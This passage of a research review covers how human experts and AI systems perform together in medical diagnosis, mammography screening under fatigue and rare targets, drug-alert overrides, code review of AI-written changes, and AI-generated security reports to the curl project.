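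The losses persist with newer AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) applied a similar method to 420 papers on generative AI. Pairs again beat people alone (by 0.53) and fell short of the better partner (by 0.35, with an interval from 0.18 to 0.52). The shortfall looks larger than in 2024, but the intervals overlap. Only 171 of the 1,955 results came from experiments that had also measured the AI alone, so the 0.35 figure is based on much less evidence than the 0.53. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

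### Doctors with language models

Medical trials of language models follow the same pattern. *The Effect of LLM Assistance on Diagnostic Accuracy* (Feuerriegel, 2025) pools 15 studies with 498 physicians and reports a modest improvement of 0.20 standard deviations over unaided physicians. In a 2026 experiment, *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians had the correct diagnosis among their top three in 65% of consultations without AI and 75% with it.

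In two studies, physicians using AI did no better than the AI alone. epocrates reports one in which GPT-4 achieved a median score of 92% for diagnostic reasoning, while physicians who used it scored 76%. Medical Economics' *AI chatbots enhance physician decision making but don't replace it* describes a 2025 trial of treatment decisions in which physicians with a chatbot only equalled the chatbot alone. The article calls this a synergistic effect, but adding physicians did not improve on the chatbot's results.

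A more structured way of working may narrow the gap. In *From Tool to Teammate*, clinicians and a customised version of GPT diagnosed each case separately, then the AI summarised where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians scored 85% when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when it gave a second opinion, about 10 and 7 percentage points higher than with conventional resources. The AI alone scored 90%, but its lead over the clinicians in both cases could be due to chance. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, reviewed studies that included all three comparisons and found that pairs did not consistently outperform AI alone.

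Medical Economics reports that some writers want doctors to step aside once an AI is reliably better at a task, arguing that adding a physician then tends to make outcomes worse. The trials support this for written cases, where the doctor and the model have the same facts. In a clinic, the doctor can also examine the patient and notice things that nobody has written down, so a trial that gives the doctor and the model the same text excludes much of what the doctor could contribute.

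Pairs can also do better when people converse with the AI. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analysed the answers of 667 people to questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Alone, the participants got 55.5% right and GPT-4o got 71%. People working with GPT-4o did better than either. Participants also improved on questions the AI could not solve alone, so they were not simply copying its answers.

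Riedl and Weidmann then applied their method to an older dataset in which 1,621 people received an AI's answer and an explanation but could not ask it anything. On every question the AI got wrong, people with its advice did worse than people without it. Those with advice gained only 21–38% of what they could have gained by always choosing the better answer. Most screening resembles this arrangement, since experts can't question a mark on a scan or a docking score. But the participants were not experts, who may be better at rejecting bad advice.

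### What the expert has to know

A pair can beat both of its members only if the expert knows something the machine does not, and can recognise when that knowledge should decide the case. Suppose the final answer is always either the expert's or the AI's. Let *r* be the share of cases where only the expert is right and *w* the share where only the AI is right. The expert keeps their own answer in a proportion *p* of the first group and *q* of the second. Then:

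$$\text{accuracy of the pair} = \text{accuracy of the AI} + rp - wq$$

For example, suppose that out of 100 cases, the AI is right in 90 and the expert in 80. Both are right in 75, only the AI in 15, and only the expert in 5. An expert who always recognised the better answer would make the pair right in 95 cases. If the expert instead kept their own answer in half of the disagreements, whether right or wrong, the pair would be right in 85, fewer than the AI alone. To improve on the AI, the expert has to be more than three times as likely to keep their own answer when only they are right as when only the AI is right.

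The radiologists studied by Agarwal and colleagues had useful information from the clinical history, but they could not combine their judgements with the AI's predictions as well as a statistical model did. The model's combination was more accurate than the AI alone (0.88 against 0.85, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The researchers calculated that the best policy would send most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who did not see its prediction.

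The same requirements apply to chemists and materials scientists. The D4 receptor screen gave little sign that chemists could predict binding better than the docking score, except perhaps in picking the molecules that would bind most tightly. Materials scientists had a clearer advantage in spotting disorder that DeepMind's predictions didn't account for, but an expert who contributes only that knowledge adds nothing once software can apply the same rule.

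## How do workload, rare errors and false alarms change what experts catch?

Most experiments on human–machine pairs give people a short, prepared set of cases. Experts at work may read for hours, find a target in fewer than one case in a hundred, and deal with many false alerts from the machine. In the largest study of fatigue within a session, experts barely got worse at finding targets, so fatigue may not be the main cause of their mistakes.

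### Two hours of mammograms

*Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2016) reports the main results of the CO-OPS trial, in which 360 readers at 46 English centres examined mammograms from 1.2 million women. In England, two readers independently judge each woman's mammograms, usually in batches of about 35. The researchers suspected that both readers lost vigilance at the same point in a batch and so missed the same women's cancers. For a random half of the batches, they had the two readers work in opposite orders, so that one would be fresh when the other was tired.

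Having the readers work in opposite orders made no difference to detection. They found cancer in 0.88% of women when they worked in opposite orders and 0.87% when they worked in the same order. Earlier records had led the researchers to expect one extra cancer per 2,000 women, and the trial was large enough to rule that out. In an unplanned analysis, a reader's odds of detecting a cancer were almost the same at the 40th case as at the first (odds ratio 0.99, 95% interval 0.93 to 1.05).

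Forty cases take only 20 to 30 minutes, so perhaps the readers had no time to get tired. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) used the same data to follow readers through consecutive batches until they took a break of at least 20 minutes. Some read 200 women's mammograms without such a break, which takes most readers over two hours. The researchers also counted cancers diagnosed within three years of a negative screen to estimate how many the readers had missed.

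Detection again did not fall significantly, but recalls did. Readers recalled 4.66% of women at the start of a session, 3.99% at the 40th woman, 3.69% at the 100th and 3.24% at the 200th. They also sped up, from 74 seconds per woman to 55. In a programme that screens two million women a year, the difference between the first and last recall rates would be 28,400 recalls. Differences between the women don't explain the decline, because both readers recalled fewer as they went on even when they saw the same women in opposite orders.

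These results are consistent with a small loss of detection. The English researchers estimated that the odds of detecting a cancer fell by 0.2% for every five women's scans read. Over 200 women that compounds to about 8%, with an interval from a 21% fall to a 3% rise. A Norwegian study of 610,104 women found that detection fell by 5% over the first 100 cases, while false alarms fell by 19%. The English estimate for 100 women is a fall of about 4%, so both studies may have measured the same small effect, although the English researchers present the Norwegian result as a partial contrast with their own.

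A shift in the decision threshold would produce this pattern. In sessions that began the working day, specificity rose from 95.3% over the first 30 women to 96.5% after the 90th. If a reader found 80% of cancers at the start and discriminated equally well throughout, sensitivity would fall to about 76% under the signal detection model. At the trial's cancer rate of about 1%, that reader would avoid about 30 false alarms for each extra cancer missed, and the second reader might still catch some of those cancers.

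Breaks partly reverse the shift. Readers recalled about 5% of women after at least eight hours away from reading, and 4.7% after breaks of 20 minutes or more. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues therefore recommend letting readers work uninterrupted for as long as they choose, instead of limiting their screen time.

The result may depend on readers being free to choose when to stop. A reader who feels tired can stop, so whoever reads the 200th case in a session usually felt able to go on. Recalls fell in the same way in sessions of every length, which shows that differences between readers who prefer long and short sessions did not cause the fall. But the study can't show what would happen to readers who had to continue.

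Who controls the pace also matters. A mammogram stays on the screen until the reader decides, unlike the signals in classic vigilance experiments. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues describe a study of 22 airport baggage screeners in which a vigilance decrement developed when images arrived quickly, but there was little sign of one at low or medium rates.

### A whole shift

Studies of whole shifts find that radiologists make more errors when they work longer or read more cases. The cause is harder to identify, because a working day also includes interruptions, mixed cases and a queue to clear.

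Ivanovic, Broadhead and colleagues (2024), in *Shift Volume Directly Impacts Neuroradiology Error Rate*, examined seven years of brain and spine scans at one American medical centre. Radiologists made 1.59 detected errors per 1,000 scans on shifts of up to 26 scans, and 2.58 on busier shifts. In a finer breakdown, the rate reached 3.03 on shifts of 67 to 90 scans. It was lower (2.07) on shifts of 91 or more, but there were few such shifts.

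If workload caused the whole difference in error rates, a hospital whose radiologists read 52 scans per shift could halve that number and prevent about one detected error for every 1,000 scans, using about 19 extra shifts. The true benefit would probably be larger, because the centre's checks caught only a fraction of all errors. Ivanovic and colleagues say that limiting shifts to 19 scans could cut errors by 57%, but the rates they report (2.36 overall and 1.34 on shifts of up to 19 scans) imply a cut of 43%.

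However, the study did not adjust for any other differences between quiet and busy shifts. Busy shifts may have been longer, which would make volume look more harmful than it is. They may also have included more simple scans, which would hide some of the harm. The researchers tried every possible cut-off and chose 26 only because it separated the two groups most clearly. Choosing a cut-off this way tends to exaggerate the difference between the groups.

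Health Imaging's *Long hours, high volumes escalate likelihood of radiologist error* describes a study of 2.9 million examinations that a teleradiology company read remotely for hospitals. A second review found a major discrepancy in 0.15% of them. Radiologists worked longer on shifts with at least one discrepancy (9.0 hours on average, compared with 8.0 on other shifts) and read more examinations per hour.

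Some of that association arises because a busier shift has more chances for error. If every examination has a 0.15% chance of a major discrepancy, a shift of 50 examinations has about a 7% chance of containing at least one, and a shift of 100 has about a 14% chance, even though the radiologist is equally accurate in both.

Discrepancies began to increase after about nine hours of a shift and peaked after ten. *Fatigue in radiology*, a 2019 review, describes a similar result for ten trainees on long shifts. Their reports had major discrepancies in 2% of cases during the last two hours, compared with 1% earlier in the shift.

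Working at night seems to matter less, at least for simpler scans. *Challenges of after-hours pediatric imaging* reports discrepancy rates of 0.13% by day and 0.14% overnight for X-rays, ultrasound and ordinary CT. For MRI and CT scans of blood vessels, the rates were 0.15% by day and 0.23% overnight. Workload does not always measurably affect accuracy either. In *Workload as a predictor of radiographer preliminary image evaluation accuracy*, the average workload of radiographers, who take the images and give a first opinion, rose by almost half from one shift to the next, but their accuracy did not change significantly.

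These studies support avoiding shifts of more than about ten hours better than they support any particular limit on the number of cases. They also don't contradict CO-OPS, because a reader can stay accurate through two hours of similar images and still make more mistakes at the end of a long day.

### When targets are rare

Rarity affects what experts catch from the first case of the day. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search for a target that appeared in 50%, 10% or 1% of displays. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, reports that they missed 7%, 16% and 30% of the targets, respectively.

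To see whether this happens in a clinic, Evans and colleagues slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. This raised the prevalence of cancer only from about 0.3% to 1%, and nobody reported noticing the extra cases. The radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers. Nine months later, six of them read all 100 cases in a laboratory session of about three hours, knowing that it was a study, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic.

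The radiologists wrongly flagged 20% of the normal cases in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, although this difference could be due to chance. A stricter threshold in the clinic would at least partly explain why they missed more cancers there and raised fewer false alarms. But if a stricter threshold alone had cut false alarms from 27% to 20%, the model predicts that they would have missed about 17% of the cancers instead of 30%. They may also have been worse at telling cancers from normal cases in the clinic (a *d′* of about 1.4 instead of 1.8), but 50 cancers and 50 normal cases are too few to be sure.

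The clinic and the laboratory differed in more than prevalence. Radiologists who know they are in a study may concentrate harder, though Evans and colleagues reply that motivation should have been higher in the clinic, where the patients seemed real. The ideal experiment would change only prevalence, but radiologists would notice if half their ordinary patients had cancer, and a laboratory test at 1% prevalence would need thousands of normal cases.

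Some kinds of target can also be very rare even when targets are common overall. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a phone game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A reviewer who sees faults every day may therefore still often miss a kind that comes up once a year.

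### A stricter threshold or less searching?

Wolfe explains the prevalence effect by proposing that when targets are rare, people need more evidence before they report one and give up searching sooner. What an employer should do depends on which of these causes the misses. If reviewers see the faults but dismiss them, telling them to flag more doubtful cases will help but will also cause more false alarms. If they never look at the faults, they need more time or a more thorough search.

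The evidence for a stricter threshold is stronger. In the meta-analysis by Caruso and colleagues, only the threshold changed reliably, and it shifted more when the gap in prevalence was wider. Their results did not differ reliably between professionals and novices. In *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) studied people who continuously monitored a changing display, so they never had to stop searching and move on to the next image. They attributed the low prevalence effect to people's thresholds for reacting to a target.

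People do search less in some tasks, though. Kunar cites an experiment in which, when targets were rare, participants made fewer eye movements and more often failed to look at the target.

Feedback makes the threshold shift larger. Caruso and colleagues found that the shift was nearly one standard deviation greater in experiments that told participants after every trial whether they had been right. When targets are rare, most of that feedback confirms that there was no target, so people may learn to expect none. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* tested the effect of feedback with images of blood cells, some of them cancerous. According to Caruso and colleagues, rarity made both experts and novices significantly stricter only when they received feedback.

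Laboratory studies may therefore overstate the prevalence effect in jobs such as code review, where people rarely learn whether they were right. However, the radiologists in Evans and colleagues' study missed 30% of the planted cancers even though they received no immediate feedback on most of the cases they cleared.

### How machine marks change prevalence

Software that marks suspicious regions splits cases into two groups, marked and unmarked, with different prevalence. In experiments, Kunar pasted cancers into 100 of 1,000 normal mammograms and had untrained volunteers look for them. Simulated detection software marked 80 of the 100 images with cancer, putting the mark in the wrong place on 20 of them, and 225 of the 900 without.

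| | Images | With cancer | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked by the software | 305 | 80 | 26% |
| Not marked | 695 | 20 | 2.9% |

Someone who learns this pattern has good reason to take marked images more seriously. But the prevalence effect predicts that they will miss more of the cancers in unmarked images, because far fewer than the original 10% of those images contain cancer. Better software makes cancer even rarer in the images it leaves unmarked. The prevalence effect may be one reason the experienced readers in Taib and colleagues' study missed so many cancers that the AI had not marked.

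Kunar describes earlier experiments that support this connection. Misses rose sharply when software marked the wrong place or marked nothing. In one study, wrong marks did more harm when targets were rare than when they were common.

Kunar's volunteers missed fewer cancers overall, and raised no more false alarms, when they searched each image before seeing any marks. When they could choose whether to see the marks, they asked for them on only 34% of trials. *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search* warns that over-reliance seems strongest when marks appear together with the image. But Kunar cites an eye-tracking study in which people covered less of the image on their first look when they knew that marks would follow.

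The volunteers were not radiologists, and the cancers came from only four originals, so these effects may not be the same size in clinics. Kunar justifies using volunteers by arguing that experts and novices share basic search mechanisms.

### Why good software still raises many false alarms

Most alerts can be false even when the false alarm rate is low. *ESR Essentials*, a guide for European radiologists, gives the example of approved software that looks for unexpected blood clots in the lungs. It has a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of 95%, but at a hospital where 3% of scans show such a clot, 63% of its alerts are false. *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection* estimates that among ordinary emergency patients, 40–50% of alerts for brain bleeds are false.

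The people who receive the alerts can dismiss most of them and risk dismissing correct ones too, or follow up on them and do a lot of unnecessary work. Hospitals have long experience of both.

### Dismissing alerts: drug safety

Prescribing software warns doctors about allergies, doses and dangerous drug combinations. In a 2006 review, van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts. Like the approval rates for commands from AI agents, these figures don't show how good the decisions were.

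Nanji and colleagues (2014) examined whether doctors in outpatient clinics were right to override alerts. The doctors overrode about 53% of alerts, and reviewers judged about half of a sample of those overrides to be appropriate. In the reviewers' opinion, the doctors filtered out bad alerts but also dismissed many they should have heeded.

The number of alerts seems to affect how often clinicians accept them. Ancker and colleagues (2017) studied 112 primary care clinicians and found that acceptance of clinical reminders was 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit. Acceptance was also lower when more of the reminders were repeats. But they found no evidence that workload reduced acceptance, or that clinicians gradually stopped responding to a newly introduced alert. This suggests clinicians were reacting to uninformative alerts and not just getting tired. The study was observational,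 however, and patients who trigger many reminders may have more urgent problems that leave less time for each one.

Alerts can be useful even when people dismiss most of them. In the prescribing experiment described earlier, correct alerts cut errors by more than half. The difficulty is removing useless alerts without also removing the ones that prevent harm.

### Following alerts: early mammography software

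Computer-aided detection (CAD) software spread through American mammography in the 2000s. Fenton and colleagues (2007) compared 43 facilities, seven of which introduced CAD during the study. At those seven, specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2% and biopsies rose by about 20%. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but that increase could have been due to chance.

In the simplest signal detection model, these figures give the same discrimination before and after CAD (a *d′* of about 2.1). The radiologists seem to have become more willing to recall women without getting better at recognising cancer. However, the study's own measure of overall accuracy, which used more detailed ratings, was significantly lower with CAD.

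A later American study found neither the extra recalls nor any benefit. Lehman and colleagues (2015) compared about 500,000 digital mammograms read with CAD and 130,000 read without it. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without, specificity was almost identical, and radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms either way. Radiologists who read both with and without CAD had lower sensitivity with it. Perhaps radiologists had learned to ignore most of the marks by then, though the study can't show this. Kunar reports that CAD was costing over $400 million a year.

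According to Kunar, one reason for the disappointment is that developers usually tested CAD on sets with many cancers. Such sets contain few normal cases to produce false marks, and readers who expect to find cancer use a looser threshold than they would in a clinic.

Newer AI has done better in actual screening, as in Sweden's MASAI trial. But that trial also changed how many radiologists read each examination, so it tested a different workflow as well as better software. CAD's failure is therefore weak evidence against current systems, but it shows that approval and wide adoption do not guarantee a benefit.

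### What to expect from each stream

The prevalence effect is the main concern where faults are rare and each proposal waits for a decision, as with mammograms, code changes and commands from AI agents. Reviewers will tend to let doubtful cases pass, and the rarest kinds of fault are the most likely to get through. A long session may make reviewers slightly less willing to flag cases. The testers' performance in Anthropic's study fell far more steeply over a session than the CO-OPS results allow for, but the testers had little at stake and may have stopped reading the prompts. Code reviewers may face a further problem if machines give them more changes to read.

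Good candidates are rare in lists of compounds or crystals, so the same effect would make experts reject too many of them. A fixed quota largely prevents this. If chemists have to choose 100 molecules, becoming stricter can't shorten the list, so the result depends only on how well they rank the candidates.

A classic vigilance decrement is most likely when the machine sets the pace, for example when someone watches an agent work in real time and has only seconds to intervene. Self-paced mammogram reading offers little guidance on such jobs.

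When most alerts are false, how people respond probably depends on which mistake they fear more. A doctor who has already chosen a drug can dismiss a warning and carry on, while a radiologist who dismisses a mark may miss a cancer. Managers can find out which mistake people are making by counting the correct alerts they dismiss and the false ones they act on. One way to do this is to plant known test cases, and Evans and colleagues suggest that hospitals could do so routinely to check their image readers.

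## What happens to code review when machines write most of the code?

In code review, a developer submits a finished change as a pull request, which is a request to merge it into the project's main code. Other developers read the changed lines, ask questions, request corrections, and approve or reject the change. When people wrote all the code, a team could only submit as many changes as it had time to write. AI lets teams submit more changes, but reviewers have no more time to read them.

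### What reviewers catch

Code reviewers mostly find problems other than bugs. Mäntylä and Lassenius (2009), in *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, classified the problems found in nine industrial reviews and 23 student reviews. About 75% did not affect the software's visible behavior, and most of these made the code harder to understand or change. Bacchelli and Bird (2013) similarly found that few review comments at Microsoft concerned defects, and those mostly pointed out small logic errors, even though developers there said finding defects was their main reason for reviewing.

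To measure how many bugs reviewers miss, researchers need code with known faults, because counting comments can't show what was missed. Edmundson and colleagues (2013) hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known security flaws, and none of them found all seven. More experienced developers were not reliably better. Developers who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones, which suggests that they differed in how readily they called something a flaw, and not only in skill.

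Braz and colleagues (2021) asked 146 people, most of them with at least three years' professional experience, to review code that failed to check its input properly. Many missed the flaw until the researchers warned them that the code contained one, and 60 of the 146 (41%) could not find it even then. Those 60 probably did not recognise the flaw when they saw it, since a hurried reading or a stricter threshold for reporting problems can't easily explain why they missed it after the warning.

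The size of a change matters too. In an experiment by Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli (2019), 50 people, mostly professional developers, reviewed one small change and two larger ones with planted defects. They found a larger share of the defects in the small change, though those defects may have been easier to find. Splitting a large change may not help, however. Di Biase and colleagues (2019) gave 28 developers the same work either as one large change or as several smaller, coherent ones. Those with the smaller changes reported fewer false problems but found no more defects. The experiment was too small to rule out a modest benefit.

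*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (OpenAI, 2024) compared human reviewers with a model trained to criticise code. Contractors inserted bugs into code written by ChatGPT, and the model caught more bugs than the contractors paid to review the code. Contractors working with the model caught about as many bugs as the model alone, and their main contribution was to reduce the number of false reports. However, the pieces of code were short and unfamiliar to the reviewers, so the experiment had little chance to show how much it helps to have worked on a system for years and know what it is meant to do.

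Bugs may also be harder to find in machine-written code. Pete Hodgson of the consultancy Tribe AI says in LeadDev's *Use of AI has us creating more code than we can review* (2026) that they are, because everything looks so thorough. To test this, researchers would have to plant the same faults in human-written and machine-written versions of the same program. The article instead cites figures from CodeRabbit, a company that sells automated review, which counted 10.83 issues per AI-generated pull request and 6.45 per human one. Those figures measure how many faults the code has, not how many of them human reviewers catch, and larger pull requests would naturally have more.

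### A company that doubled its output

The most detailed record of what happens to review comes from a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a target for developers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored.

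The company met its target after ten months. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 a month, but the researchers attribute only part of this rise to each developer's own use of AI, which they estimate multiplied the number by about 1.5. The median pull request also grew, from 35 changed lines to 61, so developers were not reaching the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

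Total volume grew 3.1 times, while the number of human reviewers grew 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The share reviewed by software rose from about 19% to 84%.

Because the volume of pull requests grew, the percentages alone can make it look as if people cut back on reviewing. The table applies them to the growing volume, which gives a different impression. It starts from 100 pull requests before the target and uses rounded shares, so its figures are approximate.

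| Human review | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Review with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approval without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| None | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

Reviewers commented on about two-thirds more pull requests than before, roughly in line with the growth in the number of reviewers. The median reviewer still commented on about three a month, but the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. The amount of careful human review per person therefore seems to have stayed the same, and nearly all the extra code was either approved without comment or not reviewed by a human.

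A reviewer may read a change carefully and still approve it without comment, because most changes are sound. But the share of changes that drew a comment fell by almost half, so either the changes needed fewer comments, perhaps because software had already pointed out the obvious problems, or reviewers were reading them less closely.

Reviewers did not review machine-written code more lightly than other code. He et al. compared AI-authored pull requests with others by the same developer in the same month, adjusting for size. After the target was set, the AI-authored ones were about as likely as the others to get a human review and received about 9% more human comments. They took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to a merge, but did not go through more rounds of revision.

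Careful review was still slower in 2026 than before the volume of changes rose sharply. Before the rise, the slowest tenth of pull requests that received a written human comment took more than about 63 hours from start to finish. This threshold peaked at about 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026. Overall delays fell that year because more changes skipped careful review. Late in the period, the company began letting software approve some changes.

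Other companies report less strain. In the survey behind LeadDev's article, 29% of respondents said that reviews took longer with AI, 24% said they saved time and 47% saw no change. Among those who still required a person to review every line of AI-written code, 38% were spending more time on review than before. People who answer a trade survey are not a random sample of developers, but the higher share in this group fits the pattern at He and colleagues' company, where the pull requests that still got careful human review were the slow ones.

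### Did quality hold up?

He et al. found no sign that the thinner review let through many more bugs, which would have forced developers to undo or repair more of their changes. Reverts, which are pull requests that undo an earlier change, became a slightly smaller share of the total. AI-authored pull requests were 5.3 percentage points more likely than others to be followed within a week by a bug fix from the same developer, but they were also 4.8 points more likely to be followed by a new feature. The developers were apparently busier overall, and the remaining difference between the two increases could easily be due to chance.

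The researchers interpret this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. That is reasonable, but both measures could miss a substantial loss.

Counting reverts misses faults that stay hidden or that nobody traces to a particular change. A team that can write repairs quickly may also prefer to fix a bad change instead of reverting it. The follow-up measure counts only fixes by the same author in the same repository within 7 or 14 days, so it misses later repairs and repairs by colleagues. It is also noisy, because about 45% of all pull requests were followed within a week by a fix from the same author, related or not.

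In the study, AI-authored pull requests were 6.7 percentage points less likely to be reverts, meaning that developers seldom used AI-labelled pull requests to undo earlier changes. The figure does not measure how often anyone had to undo the AI-authored ones.

Even accurate measures might show little difference. Suppose that 5% of changes contain a serious fault, that a review with written comments catches 30% of the faults it covers, and that nothing else catches any. Then 4.4 faulty changes in every 100 get through when 39% of changes get such a review, and 4.7 get through when 21% do. That 6% rise would be very hard to see in monthly revert figures. But because the company was merging about three times as many changes, the number of faults reaching users each month would also roughly triple, from 4.4 to about 14.5 for every 100 changes it used to merge.

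The researchers estimate that, at the level of AI use in April 2026, developers were opening 2.6 times as many bug-fix pull requests as they would have without AI, compared with 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. Without the company's issue tracker, they could not tell whether the fixes repaired old defects or new ones. AI may have helped developers clear a backlog, or it may have been creating more to repair. AI tools also write more uniform titles, which made fixes easier for the researchers to recognise.

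Automated reviewers may well have made up for the lost human attention. If those in the worked example caught just 10% of faults in 84% of changes, they would catch more faults than people had stopped catching. The study did not measure what they caught, but a test with planted faults could have.

### Agent-written changes in open source

In *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, Watanabe and colleagues examined 567 pull requests that developers had made with Claude Code in 157 open-source projects. Maintainers merged 83.8% of them, and 54.9% of those merged had no further changes, so a little under half of all the pull requests were accepted exactly as submitted. In a summary of similar research, He and colleagues write that agent-written pull requests merge faster than human ones but are accepted less often.

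A lower acceptance rate could mean that the code is worse, or that maintainers distrust it. Neither acceptance nor speed shows how closely anyone checked the code. The person who asked an agent for a change sometimes also merges it, and may have checked it thoroughly before submitting it or not at all.

*From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* covers 1.02 million reviewed pull requests from 207 projects that moved from human review to review with language models and then with agents. In projects that adopted AI gradually and in those that took up agents quickly, reviews that involved agents reached decisions faster, especially when an agent went first or several took part, but they were not of better quality. Projects may give agents the simpler changes to review, which would make the agents look faster than they are. The study also left out pull requests that nobody reviewed, the group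 that grew most at He and colleagues' company.

### Is review what holds software back?

AI has increased the amount of code much more than the amount of finished software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, to compare those who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers from a year earlier. Among developers who used all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, commits (saved sets of changes) rose by 180%, but releases (the packaged versions that users install) rose by only 30%.

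The researchers explain this with a "weak-link" model, in which each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. In a simple version with equal weights, where *X* is the amount of code and *H* is human effort at the next stage, both starting at 1, output is:

$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}X^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = 1 - \frac{1}{\sigma}$$

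The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, measures how easily one input can replace the other. Demirer and colleagues estimate it at 0.25, which makes *ρ* equal to −3. If people did no more at the next stage, doubling the code would then raise output by only 21%, and unlimited code would raise it by 26%.

Review is an obvious candidate for this weak link, and Demirer and colleagues name it as one of the human bottlenecks. But their estimates for the separate stages don't single it out:

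| Measure | After adopting all three generations of tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

By far the biggest drop comes between lines and files, before review, and probably reflects longer code more than a shortage of human attention. Review can explain only some of the drop from 2.5 times as many pull requests to 1.3 times as many releases, because other work also happens in between, such as testing, writing documentation and deciding what is worth releasing.

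Releases are also an imperfect measure of finished work, because one release can contain ten changes or a hundred. In LeadDev's survey, 32% of respondents said their releases had grown with AI-generated code, and only 5% said their releases had shrunk. So some of the missing output may be in larger releases.

At He and colleagues' company, review didn't stop the extra code from being merged. The share of pull requests that eventually merged fell only from 91% to 85%, and merged pull requests per engineer more than doubled. However, the company did this by reviewing a smaller share of its code by hand. Review limits output only if an organisation requires it, and a company under pressure to produce more can relax the requirement.

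Removing the bottleneck might not produce much more software that people want, either. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new apps had grown in most of the four marketplaces they examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not grown in any of them. The additional apps may be poor, or users may not have found them yet.

### The flood of security reports at curl

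A company can choose to review less, but volunteers who maintain widely used free software have less choice about security reports, because a report they ignore may describe a real way to attack their users. The best-documented case is curl, a program and code library for transferring data over the internet. Daniel Stenberg, its founder and lead developer, says it has perhaps 30 billion installations.

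A person who sends a security report claims that the code contains a vulnerability, a fault that an attacker could exploit, and the maintainers have to work out whether it does. According to Stenberg's *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025), curl had a security team of seven, and assessing a report took from hours to several days and usually involved more than one member.

At first, the AI-generated reports sent to the curl project were mostly nonsense. Stenberg (2025), in *Death by a thousand slops*, estimated that about 20% of the reports in the first half of 2025 were "AI slop", and that only about 5% of all reports described genuine vulnerabilities. The worst cited functions that didn't exist and crashes that had never happened. LWN, a news site about free software, describes what the project tried. curl asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four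 reports they stopped admitting it. It banned offenders, but they could return the next day with new accounts. Public shaming worked to some degree. At the start of February 2026, curl stopped paying rewards for reports.

Valid reports began arriving while the slop was still at its height. In August 2025, Google's Big Sleep team reported a real vulnerability it had found with an AI agent. Two other researchers then sent long lists of suspected problems from AI code analysers. Stenberg (2025) writes in *A new breed of analyzers* that remarkably few were completely false, and that one memory leak had been in plain sight for over a decade. By mid-October the curl team had worked through all 809 suspected problems and confirmed and fixed about 15% of them, according to Stenberg's weekly email of October 17, 2025. Many of the others were real but too minor to fix.

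The slop then almost disappeared, but the workload grew. *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that from March 2026 the share of confirmed vulnerabilities was back at 15–16%, and reports were arriving at about double the 2025 rate. By May, the team was receiving more than one a day. At two reports a week and 5% valid, as in early 2025, the team would confirm about one vulnerability every ten weeks. At seven a week and 15% valid, it would confirm about one a week. Each confirmed vulnerability needs a patch, an investigation of when the fault arose and a public advisory. Stenberg's slides for *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) add that better reports take longer to assess. A made-up function takes minutes to rule out, but a correct description of an odd sequence of events may take a day to judge.

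Machines are still bad at judging whether a bug matters for security. The table shows the maintainers' verdicts on two sets of findings that Anthropic's AI had classed as vulnerabilities. The first set comes from a scan with Anthropic's Mythos model, which Stenberg described in May 2026. The second comes from Anthropic's scanning service for open-source projects, which *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) covers.

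| Scan | Claimed vulnerabilities | Confirmed | Ordinary bugs | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos, May 2026 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| OSS-Scanner, November 2026 | 45 | 5 | 36 | 4 |

Of the second scan's 45 findings, 11% were vulnerabilities and 91% were real faults of some kind. The first figure was lower because curl's maintainers had recently raised their standard for what counts as a minor vulnerability. One finding was the reverse of the truth, and applying its suggested patch without checking it would have introduced the weakness it described into curl.

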